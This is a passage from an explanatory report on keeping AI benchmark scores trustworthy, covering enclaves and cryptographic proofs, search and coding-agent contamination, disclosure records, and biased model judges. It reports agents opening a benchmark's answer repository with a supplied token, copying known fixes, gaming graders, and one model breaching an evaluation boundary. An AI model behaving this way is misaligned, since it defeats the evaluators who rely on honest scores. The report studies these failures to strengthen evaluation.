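| Enclave | Yes | Yes | The chip maker, the software and whoever has physical access | 276 seconds, 26 GB |
| Multi-party computation | Yes | Yes, but not the architecture | Cryptography, and usually both sides' honesty in following the protocol | 17.6 hours, 199,000 GB |
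| Zero-knowledge proof | No | Yes, but not the general architecture | Cryptography | Not tested in TRUCE |

The enclave added only about 1% to the running time. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) also found a delay of just under 1%, for a 32-billion-parameter model with long inputs. But when Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed 8-billion-parameter model in an enclave without a GPU on Amazon's cloud, it cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU.

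Multi-party computation was about 230 times slower than using the third party and exchanged nearly 39 gigabytes of data per item. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) also attributes much of the overhead to communication. A reasoning model would make this far worse because the two machines have to exchange additional data for every token it writes.

Newer systems are faster. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combines multi-party computation with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data. Compared with earlier systems of this kind, it cuts communication by a factor of 1.4 to 30.4 and total delay by a factor of 1.3 to 9.8. But the models tested, in the style of BERT and GPT, are far smaller than today's leading models. *FuseFSS* (2026) improves on the method behind TRUCE's figures, but its main tests use inputs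 of only 128 tokens. For now, the technique could work for a short multiple-choice test of a small model, but not for a benchmark in which a frontier model writes thousands of tokens per item.

Zero-knowledge proofs have improved more. The older system zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama 2 7B, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). *Sable* (Solberg, November 2026) reported proving a 4,096-token sequence from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. At that rate, proving 1,000 such sequences would take about 26 hours and cost $64.

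But Sable's proofs don't fully hide the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so he recommends Sable for open models. He also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that hides the weights and has proved outputs of a 400-billion-parameter model. By default, each FlashProve proof checks only one token.

Both systems prove the output of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because floating-point arithmetic can give slightly different results on different machines. The proven score therefore belongs to the whole-number version, and the evaluator should check how close it is to the original model's score. On one text dataset, Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model agreed with the original on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time.

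These proofs can't keep items secret, but they could protect a test that the evaluator plans to use only once. The developer would first publish a commitment to its weights, a code that ties it to those weights without revealing them. The evaluator would then release the items, and the developer would prove that the answers came from the committed weights. Training on the items afterwards wouldn't change the score.

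Having a third party run the test adds almost no computation and works for a model of any size. But as Bucknall and colleagues note, developers would have to give up some control over the evaluation, and both sides would have to agree on someone trustworthy and unbiased. The third party could also leak both sides' secrets. For most evaluators testing a closed model on a private benchmark, a GPU enclave on neutral premises is currently the best compromise, as long as they don't rely on its attestation against someone with access to the server.

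### What an attestation doesn't cover

Even a perfect enclave shows only that certain software processed certain data and produced a certain result. If the answer key has a mistake, the enclave will produce and sign a wrong score.

An auditor can check a random sample of the items, but then has to be sure that the evaluator runs the test with the set the sample came from. Rajore and colleagues suggest that the evaluator publish a cryptographic commitment to every item before the audit. The auditor picks some items at random, and the evaluator reveals those. Before running the test, the enclave checks all the items against the commitments, so the evaluator can't swap in worse ones after the audit.

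The enclave can confirm which marking program ran, but not whether it marks correctly. Running a model judge in an enclave doesn't make it any less lenient. In the Gemini pilot, people marked the answers after the answers had left the enclave, so the attestation didn't cover the marking.

The enclave also doesn't reveal what the model trained on, so it can't rule out derivative or distributional contamination. AILuminate's reserve prompts were new to every model, but a model could have trained on prompts of the same kind.

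Finally, the model in the enclave may not be the one customers use. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. An AI developer wouldn't need a way to detect tests, because it usually knows when one is taking place and could supply a different version of the model.

Schnabl and colleagues' system ties the score to the model's weights. During the test, the enclave hashes the model, the test code and the items, and publishes an attestation that links all three hashes to the score. The developer later offers the model to the public from another enclave, which hashes the weights and won't start if the result doesn't match the attested hash. Each reply comes with an attestation, so a user can confirm that it came from the model that was tested.

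This works only if the developer uses enclaves to serve every customer who wants the guarantee. The system also lets a developer test a compressed version of a model and publish an attestation that it came from the full one, but the two can still perform differently. In the team's experiment, a compressed Llama model scored 51.4% on MMLU in the enclave, and the uncompressed one scored 58.9% on a GPU. Part of that gap came from a difference in how much text the two setups could process at once.

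South and colleagues offer a cheaper check that doesn't need enclaves. A customer can pick any past answer and challenge the developer to prove that it came from the tested weights. If the developer uses a different model for a share s of requests, the chance that k random challenges expose it is

P = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If the developer swaps out the tested model for 5% of requests, challenging 59 answers gives a 95% chance of catching it. The developer must not know in advance which answers customers will challenge, or it could use the tested model for only those.

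A model with the same weights can still perform differently with another system prompt (the standing instructions a developer adds to every conversation), a lower limit on reasoning, or a different set of tools. An evaluator who wants the score to apply to the product on sale needs the attestation to cover these settings too.

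## Controlling the run and reporting the score

A model with tools may find an item's answer during the test, even if the item is secret and absent from its training data. *SlackBench* (2026), a benchmark of collaborative software projects, gave agents an access token for GitHub, a site that hosts code. The token also opened the benchmark's own repository, which held every question and reference answer, and a few agents went straight to it. *SlackBench* now plans to give the full set of answers only to researchers who ask. That would keep the answers off the web, but it wouldn't have prevented this leak, because the agents got in with the token they were given for the test.

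This is contamination by the acquired route. Evaluators can do more about this route than the others because they usually decide which files, tools and websites the model can reach.

### Answers found by searching

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three of Perplexity's search agents on question-and-answer benchmarks. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent's sources included a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face. This happened for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1% in SimpleQA (short factual questions) and 2% to 4% in GPQA. Sometimes an agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in the dataset, and submitted that one instead. People who re-uploaded the datasets had sometimes removed the canary strings.

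When the team blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the contaminated questions fell by about 15 points. If the fall was that large on Humanity's Last Exam, the leak raised the score on the whole benchmark by about half a point (0.034 × 15). The count of contaminated questions is rough because the check for Humanity's Last Exam looks for the letters "hle" in a Hugging Face address. It would flag a dataset with "athletes" in its address and miss a copy of the benchmark on another site.

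An agent can also find a page about a benchmark without finding the answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of each separately in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, using six medical benchmarks and mainly Alibaba's open agent Tongyi DeepResearch. When a likely benchmark page appeared in the search results, accuracy was higher on four benchmarks and lower on two. When the agent opened a page that contained the answer, it was usually right. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, it found the answers to 507 of 2,089 questions. It got about 95% of those right, compared with about 85% of the rest. If it would otherwise have scored 85% on the leaked questions too, the leak added about 2.5 points to its overall score.

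The paper's headline figure, inflation of up to 4% on part of Humanity's Last Exam, looks too high. It matches the gap between the agent's overall score (24.8%) and its score on questions with no benchmark page in the results (20.8%). But the team detected leaked answers for only 3 of the 149 questions, and those could add at most 2 points to the score.

A high leak rate can also have little effect on the score. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a medical licensing benchmark. It scored 97% without web search and 99% with it, so the leaked answers could not have raised its score much.

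BrowseComp's 1,266 questions test web browsing, so an evaluator can't block the web. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered its BrowseComp scores for Claude Opus 4.6 after an improved detection system found leaks that the original had missed. In the setup where one agent directs several others, the system flagged 11 questions. Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and reran those questions, and the model still solved 8 of them. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 answers wrong would have lowered the score by 0.87 points instead of 0.24, so an evaluator should rerun contaminated questions where possible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 relied on the leaks more and could solve only 5 of its 11 flagged questions without them.

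### Fixes found by coding agents

Leaks can matter much more in coding benchmarks made from public projects, because someone has already published a fix for every bug. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain's study for the coding company Cursor, examined 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. Without seeing which runs had passed, a model judge classified how the agent reached each fix. In 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the known fix, usually from the web and sometimes from the project history left in the test environment.

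The model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when the history was removed and the network restricted. The retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of the original score (0.63 × 87.1), but the score fell by only 14, so the model could probably have solved most of those tasks without looking up the fix. The 14 points may still overstate the inflation, because the restrictions also blocked legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation.

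The effect was large enough to change a ranking. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor's Composer 2.5 scored 79.2% in the standard environment, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 76.3%. In the stricter environment, Composer fell to 71.6%, behind Opus at 76.1%. Cursor has an interest in discrediting public benchmarks because it promotes a private one, but this result counts against its own product.

Other teams have found similar effects. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that a frontier model copied the reference fix word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The paper also cites a separate study in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes. If the leaks had made no difference, the two numbers should have been similar.

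Older evidence suggested a much smaller problem. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its past test transcripts for cheating. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, reports that agents succeeded by finding the solution in at least 0.1% of runs on SWE-bench Verified and at least 0.3% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. These figures date from 2025 or earlier. Jain's results also suggest that the problem grew with newer models, since the stricter environment lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by less than a point on either benchmark.

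Looking up fixes may matter less once models can solve nearly every task without web access. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2 that way, so looking up fixes could have raised its score by at most 0.6 percentage points. It may still have trained on the fixes, and no restriction during the test can undo that.

### Setting up and watching the run

The evaluator should first remove answers from the test environment. For a bug-fixing task, this means deleting the project history from after the bug report, along with any leftover solutions or hidden tests. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes a way to test whether such leftovers affect the score. The evaluator runs the same tasks in the original environment and in a copy with only the later history removed. If the score drops by more than the normal variation between runs, the model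 was probably using that history.

Evaluators should also mark solutions in an environment the agent hasn't worked in. SWE-bench Pro originally marked each solution in the agent's own environment, so changes outside the submitted code could affect the result. Dan and colleagues now apply the submitted code to a fresh copy of the environment and mark it there. This mainly prevents what Hamin and Edelman call grader gaming, in which a model exploits the marking instead of finding the answer. On one internal CAISI benchmark, at least 4.8% of runs succeeded through grader gaming.

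Dan and colleagues also restrict network access. They let the test environment contact only the server that runs the model, and they switch off any web tools that run outside that environment. If tasks need software packages, an evaluator can add approved package sites. A list of permitted sites is safer than a list of blocked ones, because a blocklist works only if the evaluator has found every copy of the answers.

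Wang and colleagues recommend giving every agent the same closed collection of pages in tests of web research. The evaluator still has to check that collection for leaked answers. The research agent Valyu, which seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers on MedQA but had a leak rate of 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

Reading the transcripts can catch leaks that these measures miss. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three model judges receive each transcript, the reference solution and examples of known kinds of cheating. Each judge rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI counts a case if the average is at least 5. People should check a sample of the transcripts that such a system passes as well as the ones it flags. On one benchmark, Wang and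 colleagues' automatic detector found only 83% of the leaked answers people had identified.

Hamin and Edelman also recommend putting clear rules in the prompt. This makes comparisons fairer, since every model is told what the test allows. But Angulo and colleagues don't count such rules as a control, because the rules work only if the model follows them.

Isolation can fail against a capable model, as it did during an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026. A model that gets past the boundary may also be able to alter its own transcript, so the evaluator needs evidence from outside the test environment. Angulo and colleagues suggest three measures that can reveal a breach, though not prevent one: monitoring traffic at the edge of the network, planting canary strings in the answer key so that a theft is easier to detect, and checking after the run that the boundary held.

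### A disclosure record for each score

Acquired contamination depends on the particular run, so Angulo and colleagues attach their disclosure form to each published score rather than to the benchmark. The form has four fields:

- **Strata:** the score for each subgroup of items, with the number of items and a margin of error.
- **Test conditions and budget:** the software that runs the model and its version, the limits on time or computing, the number of attempts, and how the evaluator chose among them.
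- **Contamination controls:** a separate entry for each of the five routes, which can be "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable".
- **Regeneration:** whether the evaluator has published a procedure for producing new items.

An evaluator who enters "unknown" should say whether the answer is impossible for them to verify, unchecked, or confidential. Without the "unknown" option, an evaluator testing a closed model would have to leave the entry blank or claim knowledge of its training data that only the developer has.

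The record below is for an invented benchmark of 300 private bug-fixing tasks based on public software projects. A closed model solved 186 of them, or 62%.

| Field | Entry | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Strata | Python: 68% ± 7 (180 tasks); Go: 57% ± 12 (70); Rust: 46% ± 14 (50) | Only the arithmetic |
| Test conditions and budget | Version 2.1 of a public agent program; 200 steps; one attempt per task | The program, but not whether the evaluator used these settings |
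| Direct | Unknown (can't verify): the tasks are unpublished, but earlier tests sent them to the developer | No |
| Derivative | Not controlled: 45 bug reports were online before the training cutoff | Only if the evaluator names the reports |
| Temporal | Unknown (can't verify): all fixes are newer than the stated cutoff | The dates, if the evaluator names the fixes, but not the cutoff |
| Distributional | Unknown (not checked): no altered versions tested | No |
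| Acquired | Controlled: later history removed; network limited to the model's server; all transcripts read; traffic monitored from outside, with no breach found | Only with access to the environment, transcripts and traffic logs |
| Regeneration | No procedure published; scores not comparable after June 2027 | Yes, by looking for a published procedure |

An outsider can fully check only the last entry. Publishing the tasks and transcripts would let outsiders check several others, but would also leak the benchmark. An evaluator with private items could instead show this material to an auditor.

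The acquired entry is the easiest to overstate. Under Angulo and colleagues' rules, an evaluator can enter "controlled" only after dealing with leftover files, web access and possible breaches, where each applies. In their worked example, they enter "controlled" for a run with no boundary monitoring. Their checking software flags this, and by their rules the entry should be "unknown".

### How much evaluators disclose now

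The two coders who tested Angulo and colleagues' scheme also recorded how much of this information is already public in system cards, benchmark papers and third-party reports. They looked at only one evaluation per document, normally the first capability score in the main text. The disclosure rates come from 38 documents, and the agreement figures from the 29 that remained after a practice round. The table measures the coders' agreement with kappa, which rare disclosures pull towards 0, and AC2, which they affect less.

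| Field | Fully reported | At least mentioned | Kappa | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strata | 39% | 58% | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Test conditions and budget | 13% | 92% | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| Direct | 5% | 21% | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| Derivative | 0% | 11% | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| Temporal | 8% | 16% | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| Distributional | 8% | 11% | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Acquired | 5% | 38% | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Regeneration | 11% | 50% | 0.35 | 0.69 |

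No document addressed all five routes. The 5% figure for acquired contamination represents one document out of 21, because it covers only documents in which the model could access something outside its parameters.

Before the coding began, Angulo and colleagues set an AC2 of 0.6 as the threshold for acceptable agreement. Agreement on strata and acquired contamination fell below it. For the derivative, temporal and distributional routes, the coders mostly agreed that a document contained nothing relevant. This agreement is good evidence that disclosure is rare, but it doesn't show whether coders would agree about documents that did disclose something.

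Angulo and colleagues consider the other three fields reliable enough for outsiders to code. That overstates the reliability of test conditions and budget, where the coders gave the same code to only 48% of documents. On 11 documents, one coder accepted the description of the testing software and the other didn't. One of the paper's authors resolved all 11 by coding them as partial disclosures, so a more lenient reader might have found a figure above 13%. The coders also disagreed partly because they were looking at different evaluations. They chose the same benchmark in only 25 of the 35 documents that both included.

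The audit therefore indicates that full disclosure is uncommon, but the percentages are approximate. It also measures only what evaluators reported. An evaluator may have blocked the web and read every transcript without mentioning it, or described those controls only for a later evaluation in the same document.

### Audit trails and the problem of self-reporting

Readers can't tell from a record of one run whether the benchmark's items are any good. Ganhotra argues for a wider rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would cover how people reviewed the items, which ones they removed, any unstated requirements in the tests, what the makers did to limit leaks, and how uncertain the scores are. If some items are cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would also include a separate score for those.

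Suppose that, in the invented record, the model solved 35 of the 45 tasks whose bug reports were online before the cutoff (78%) and 151 of the other 255 (59%). The gap is about 19 points, with a standard error of about 7, so it's unlikely to be due to chance. The older bugs might be easier, but a reader would still have good reason to prefer the second score, 59%, to the headline score of 62%.

Ganhotra points out that developers already know about some of these problems. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, it reported the model's SWE-bench Pro score despite noting evidence of memorisation. OpenAI also published the overall findings of its SWE-bench audits without saying which tasks it had judged faulty, so other evaluators can't drop those tasks.

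Ganhotra wants the same standard applied to developers' internal benchmarks. The GPT-5.5 announcement reports 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but doesn't describe the tasks or give results for other companies' models. An audit trail would at least show which tasks the 4.6-point improvement was measured on.

The main objection is that whoever publishes the score also writes the disclosure. Angulo and colleagues accept that their form can't stop anyone from making a false claim. They also warn that filling it in could become a ritual, with evaluators writing "controlled" five times without evidence. A careless reader might then trust a bad score more than if there had been no form.

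Specific disclosures are still useful because someone can later prove them wrong. A single line in a traffic log could disprove a claim that the model had no web access, whereas "We took steps to prevent contamination" is almost impossible to disprove. The evaluator therefore has to keep the evidence. Publishing a hash of the transcripts and logs alongside the score would let an auditor confirm that nobody had edited them since, without revealing any of the items. It would not show that the logs were complete or accurate when the evaluator made the hash.

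## Deciding whether the judge is still independent

A reader who can't inspect an evaluator's logs has to decide whether to trust the evaluator. A judge is independent when those who write, hold, run and mark the test have no stake in the tested model's score and do not share the model's errors.

A judge can lose its independence by having a stake in the result or by sharing the tested model's errors, and either can happen without the other. People have a stake if they own part of the developer, take its money, or need its permission to test the next model. If a model judge learned from the same data as the tested model, or from that model's answers, the two may make the same mistake, and the judge will then mark it as correct. Replacing a paid evaluator with an unpaid one removes a stake, but it doesn't remove the shared errors if both use the same model judge.

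### Who does what in a test

Listing who does each of six jobs helps in checking for both problems. Hosting here means running the model, which usually lets the host see the items.

| Job | Fresh items | Generated items | Graded reasoning | Held-out sets | Enclaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the items | Contest organisers, researchers, programmers | A template's author or a language model | The benchmark's makers | The evaluator or hired experts | The evaluator |
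| Fixes the answers | The same people, or an event | A program or a language model | Experts, or a model that drafts the marking scheme | The evaluator or hired experts | The evaluator |
| Marks | Usually a program | A program or a model judge | Usually a model judge | A program, a model judge or people | The agreed program, or people afterwards |
| Hosts | The developer, if the model is closed | The developer, if the model is closed | The developer, if the model is closed | The developer, if the model is closed | A cloud provider |
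| Certifies | Usually nobody | Anyone, if the generator is public | Experts who re-mark a sample | An auditor, if there is one | The chip maker, sometimes with the cloud provider |
| Publishes | The evaluator | The evaluator | The evaluator | The evaluator or the developer | Whoever the two sides agreed on |

For each entry, the evaluator should ask whether that party gains from a particular score and whether it could have learned the same mistakes as the tested model. Contest organisers write problems for people and have no stake in how any model scores. But even good benchmarks sometimes rely on a party that is less clearly independent. MathArena uses GPT-6 Astra to write its ArXivMath questions, and GPT-6.1 Sol, from the same developer, came first on the October edition. GPT-6.1 Sol may be the best model, and a person also reviews the questions, but the score alone can't rule out some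 bias towards the developer's own models.

### When a model writes and marks its own test

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured self-bias by having the same model write the test texts and score the translations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language in Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that wrote the original scored the translations from 1 to 6. The team converted the scores to ranks, with 1 as the best.

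Let θ(i, j) be the average rank of model i on the test that model j wrote and marked. With three models, the self-bias of model i is

bias(i) = θ(i, i) − [θ(i, j) + θ(i, k)]/2

A negative value means that the model ranks itself better than the other two rank it.

| Model being ranked | On Gemini's test | On GPT's test | On Claude's test | Self-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 | −0.261 |
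| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 | −0.294 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 | −0.550 |

Each model came first on its own test. Claude's self-bias, for example, is 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782)/2 = −0.550. But the other models' rankings aren't a neutral standard, because a judge that ranks itself higher also ranks its rivals lower. A fair model would therefore seem to favour itself if the other two favoured themselves. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they measure relative self-preference rather than error against a known truth.

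They also tried to isolate the effect of writing by having an unrelated translation metric score the translations of each model's texts. To isolate the effect of marking, they had the models score translations of texts that people had written.

| Job done by the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Marking only | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
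| Both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Adding marking to writing increased the bias for all three models. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, but only Claude's results look like compounding, because for Gemini and GPT-4.1 marking alone produced a larger bias than both jobs together. This comparison is rough, since the marking-only test used different texts. Still, an evaluator who can hand over only one of the two jobs should probably hand over the marking.

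The team chose languages with little written material online because the models' translations from them still differ in quality. When the models translated Chinese into English, nearly every average score was between 5.5 and 6 out of 6, which left little room for favouritism. People also most need machine-written tests in the languages the team chose, because few human-written ones exist. But the choice makes self-bias look larger than it would in most benchmarks. When the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, self-bias never exceeded 0.15 in either direction.

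One reason for the difference is that the models write poor Aymara and Bemba, each in its own way. About 22% of Gemini's texts repeated the same phrases at least ten times. One repeated a single Aymara word over and over, and Gemini translated the whole run as "various other activities". Gemini was better than its rivals at cleaning up this kind of text, so the flaws in its own writing raised its translation score.

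Good English doesn't always remove the bias. In a second experiment, the models wrote prompts for a chatbot and graded the replies. GPT-4.1's self-bias was about −0.21 in both English and Korean, almost the same as its −0.218 in Bemba, although Xu and colleagues describe self-bias in English and Korean as near zero.

### Answer keys with the author's mistakes

Self-bias can also affect tests with definite answers. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write benchmarks in mathematics and language understanding. They divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a reference group, then compared this ratio on the model's own test and a human-written one. On average, the ratio was 0.103 higher on the model's own mathematics test and 0.058 higher on its own language test.

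About two-thirds of the bias in mathematics came from wrong answer keys. The rest came from models choosing topics they were good at (18%) and wording questions in a familiar style (15%). Suppose a model writes 100 questions and gets 12 of the answers wrong, roughly the error rate Yuan and colleagues found. If it repeats nine of those mistakes when it takes the test, it gets nine marks for them, while a better model that answers all 12 questions correctly gets no marks for them.

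The comparison with human-written tests can understate a model's self-bias, because a model that has trained on MATH will have too high a ratio on MATH. The team found signs of this in several models.

Silencer reduces self-bias by having several models collaborate on writing tests. They combine their lists of topics, paraphrase one another's questions, and compare answers before settling the answer key. Silencer then pools the tests, giving more weight to those whose results agree with the pooled results. In mathematics, the changes to individual questions reduced self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Pooling cut it to 0.022, and weighting to 0.014. Most of the improvement therefore comes from dilution, since a model that writes a fifth of a test can favour itself on only a fifth of the questions.

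Dilution makes a test fairer to the models that wrote it, but not necessarily more accurate. The share of correct answer keys rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%, and that figure depends on OpenAI's o3-mini, which Yuan and colleagues used instead of human checkers. If all seven models make the same mistake, none has an advantage over the others, so the measured self-bias is zero, but a newer model that answers correctly is marked wrong. The weighting could make this worse, because it penalises a test that disagrees with the majority even when that test is right.

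### Judges that taught the tested model

A judge may also favour a model that learned from it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The three models that wrote the answers then judged the trained copies two at a time.

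The leakage score compares the win rate a student gets from its own teacher with the average of the win rates it gets from both teachers. The score is the amount by which the first exceeds the average, as a percentage of the average. For Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, it was 23.6%. If the students were equally good, that score would mean each teacher gave its own student a win rate of about 62% and the other teacher's student about 38%.

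Leakage fell as the judge became less closely related to the teacher.

| Relation between the judge and the student's teacher | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher had itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

All the large leakage scores in Li and colleagues' main experiment come from pairs that include Gemini, although they describe the problem as widespread. For the GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 pair, leakage was −0.1% for the Mistral students and 1.7% for the Qwen students. The table covers only the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, so an evaluator shouldn't assume the same rates for other judges.

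Evaluators can't easily avoid related judges, because developers rarely disclose which models' answers they trained on. The judges did no better than chance at recognising their own students' work, although a small program trained for the purpose could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time. Much of the bias seems to come from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits, leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was lowest on mathematics questions and higher on writing and programming.

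### When a model is right to prefer itself

A model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better, so the preference alone doesn't show bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics, general knowledge and programming, where answers can be checked. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Judges that were better at a task were generally better at judging it too.

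On mathematics questions where only one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 96.6% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time.

These figures are compatible because a strong model is rarely the one that is wrong in a disagreement. Suppose the judge's answer is right on 96 of 100 disputed questions, and it picks itself on all 96. If it also picks itself on 86% of the other four, its self-preference is justified about 96.5% of the time. A judge that always picked itself, without reading either answer, would be justified 96% of the time. The high percentage is therefore weak evidence of good judgement, particularly as several of the opponents were small models.

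The 86% matters more for a benchmark. Evaluators often want to know whether a new model is better than the current best one. If the current best model is the judge, the new model will have the better answer to many of the questions on which the two disagree, and the judge is least reliable on those questions. Letting judges reason at length before giving a verdict reduced this harmful preference in every model that Chen and colleagues tested.

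### Do mixed panels help?

Many evaluators use a panel of judges from different companies, hoping the judges' errors will cancel out. This works well only if the errors are largely independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had labelled each question, and Kohli took the majority answer as correct.

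If the average correlation between two judges' errors is φ, a panel of k judges is worth about

n = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, n is 9/4.128, or 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel got 72.0% of the answers right, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On the other three datasets, the panel did worse than its best member by 2.5 to 6.5 points, although an evaluator would need correct answers to identify that member. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

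Choosing judges from different companies barely reduced their shared errors. The average error correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Using less closely related models therefore seems to reduce favouritism, as in Li and colleagues' table, much more than it reduces shared error. Step-by-step reasoning made Chen and colleagues' judges less partial to their own mistakes, but it raised the average error correlation in Kohli's panel to 0.456.

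Some of these "errors" are debatable because people disagreed about many of the questions. Where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the panel was worth 2.67 votes, better but still far from nine. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. That comparison favours people because the estimate draws their answers from the same pool used to determine which answers were correct. The panel only classified sentences and compared short answers, so its judges' errors may be more or less correlated when they mark long proofs.

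A panel of judges still helps reduce one judge's favouritism. The evaluator should leave the tested model and its known relatives out of it, but apply the same voting rule to every model. Agreement among the judges isn't a reason to skip human checking.

### Calibrating against people

Li and colleagues compared several ways to correct a judge, using answers that people had already ranked. They measured bias as how often the judge chose GPT-4's student when people had preferred an unrelated model, minus how often it made the opposite error. GPT-4 began with a bias of 17.8 points in favour of its students. Neither telling it to be fair (18.3) nor paraphrasing the answers (18.7) helped, but adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced the bias to 7.3 points.

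Human calibration can correct an error that every model on the panel shares, but it takes many human labels. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that if a judge is no better than the model it marks, no correction method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. An evaluator who would need experts to mark 1,000 answers without a model judge would still need them to mark at least 500 with such a judge. This limit matters most for tests of the newest models, which may be better than any available judge.

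Human experts also make mistakes and have interests of their own. They should grade each answer without knowing which model wrote it, and the evaluator should disclose who paid the experts.

### FrontierMath and OpenAI's money

FrontierMath shows how a stake can arise in a benchmark with carefully vetted questions. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, announced it in November 2024 as a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. According to The Decoder, OpenAI later reported that its o3 model had scored 25.2%, up from a previous best of 2.0%.

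OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI acknowledged the company's support around the time of the o3 announcement, but didn't explain the terms until January 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to most of the solutions. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the results, but it couldn't share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. It had also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, which many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about.

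Epoch AI said in a reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement. But OpenAI also ran the o3 test itself, so one company owned the problems, held most of the answers, hosted the model and published the score. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed the score was accurate but wrote that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test on held-out problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

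For that test, Epoch AI planned to withhold the solutions to 50 problems, though OpenAI would still receive the questions. A set of 50 can reveal only a large advantage. If a model's true accuracy is 25%, the gap between its score on those 50 and its score on the other 250 has a standard error of 6.7 points. The gap would have to exceed about 13 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

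The arrangement is now much easier to see. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the current results page for the hardest problems, has a standing notice that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. The conflict of interest remains, but readers can now take it into account.

The same page also reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 more in June 2026, which together made up 42% of the benchmark. Most outsiders couldn't have found these errors because they had never seen the problems. A developer with access to the solutions could in principle have learned which wrong answers would earn marks. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this, but the possibility is a good reason not to give one developer an answer key that its competitors can't see.

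### Nonprofit, government and peer-run evaluators

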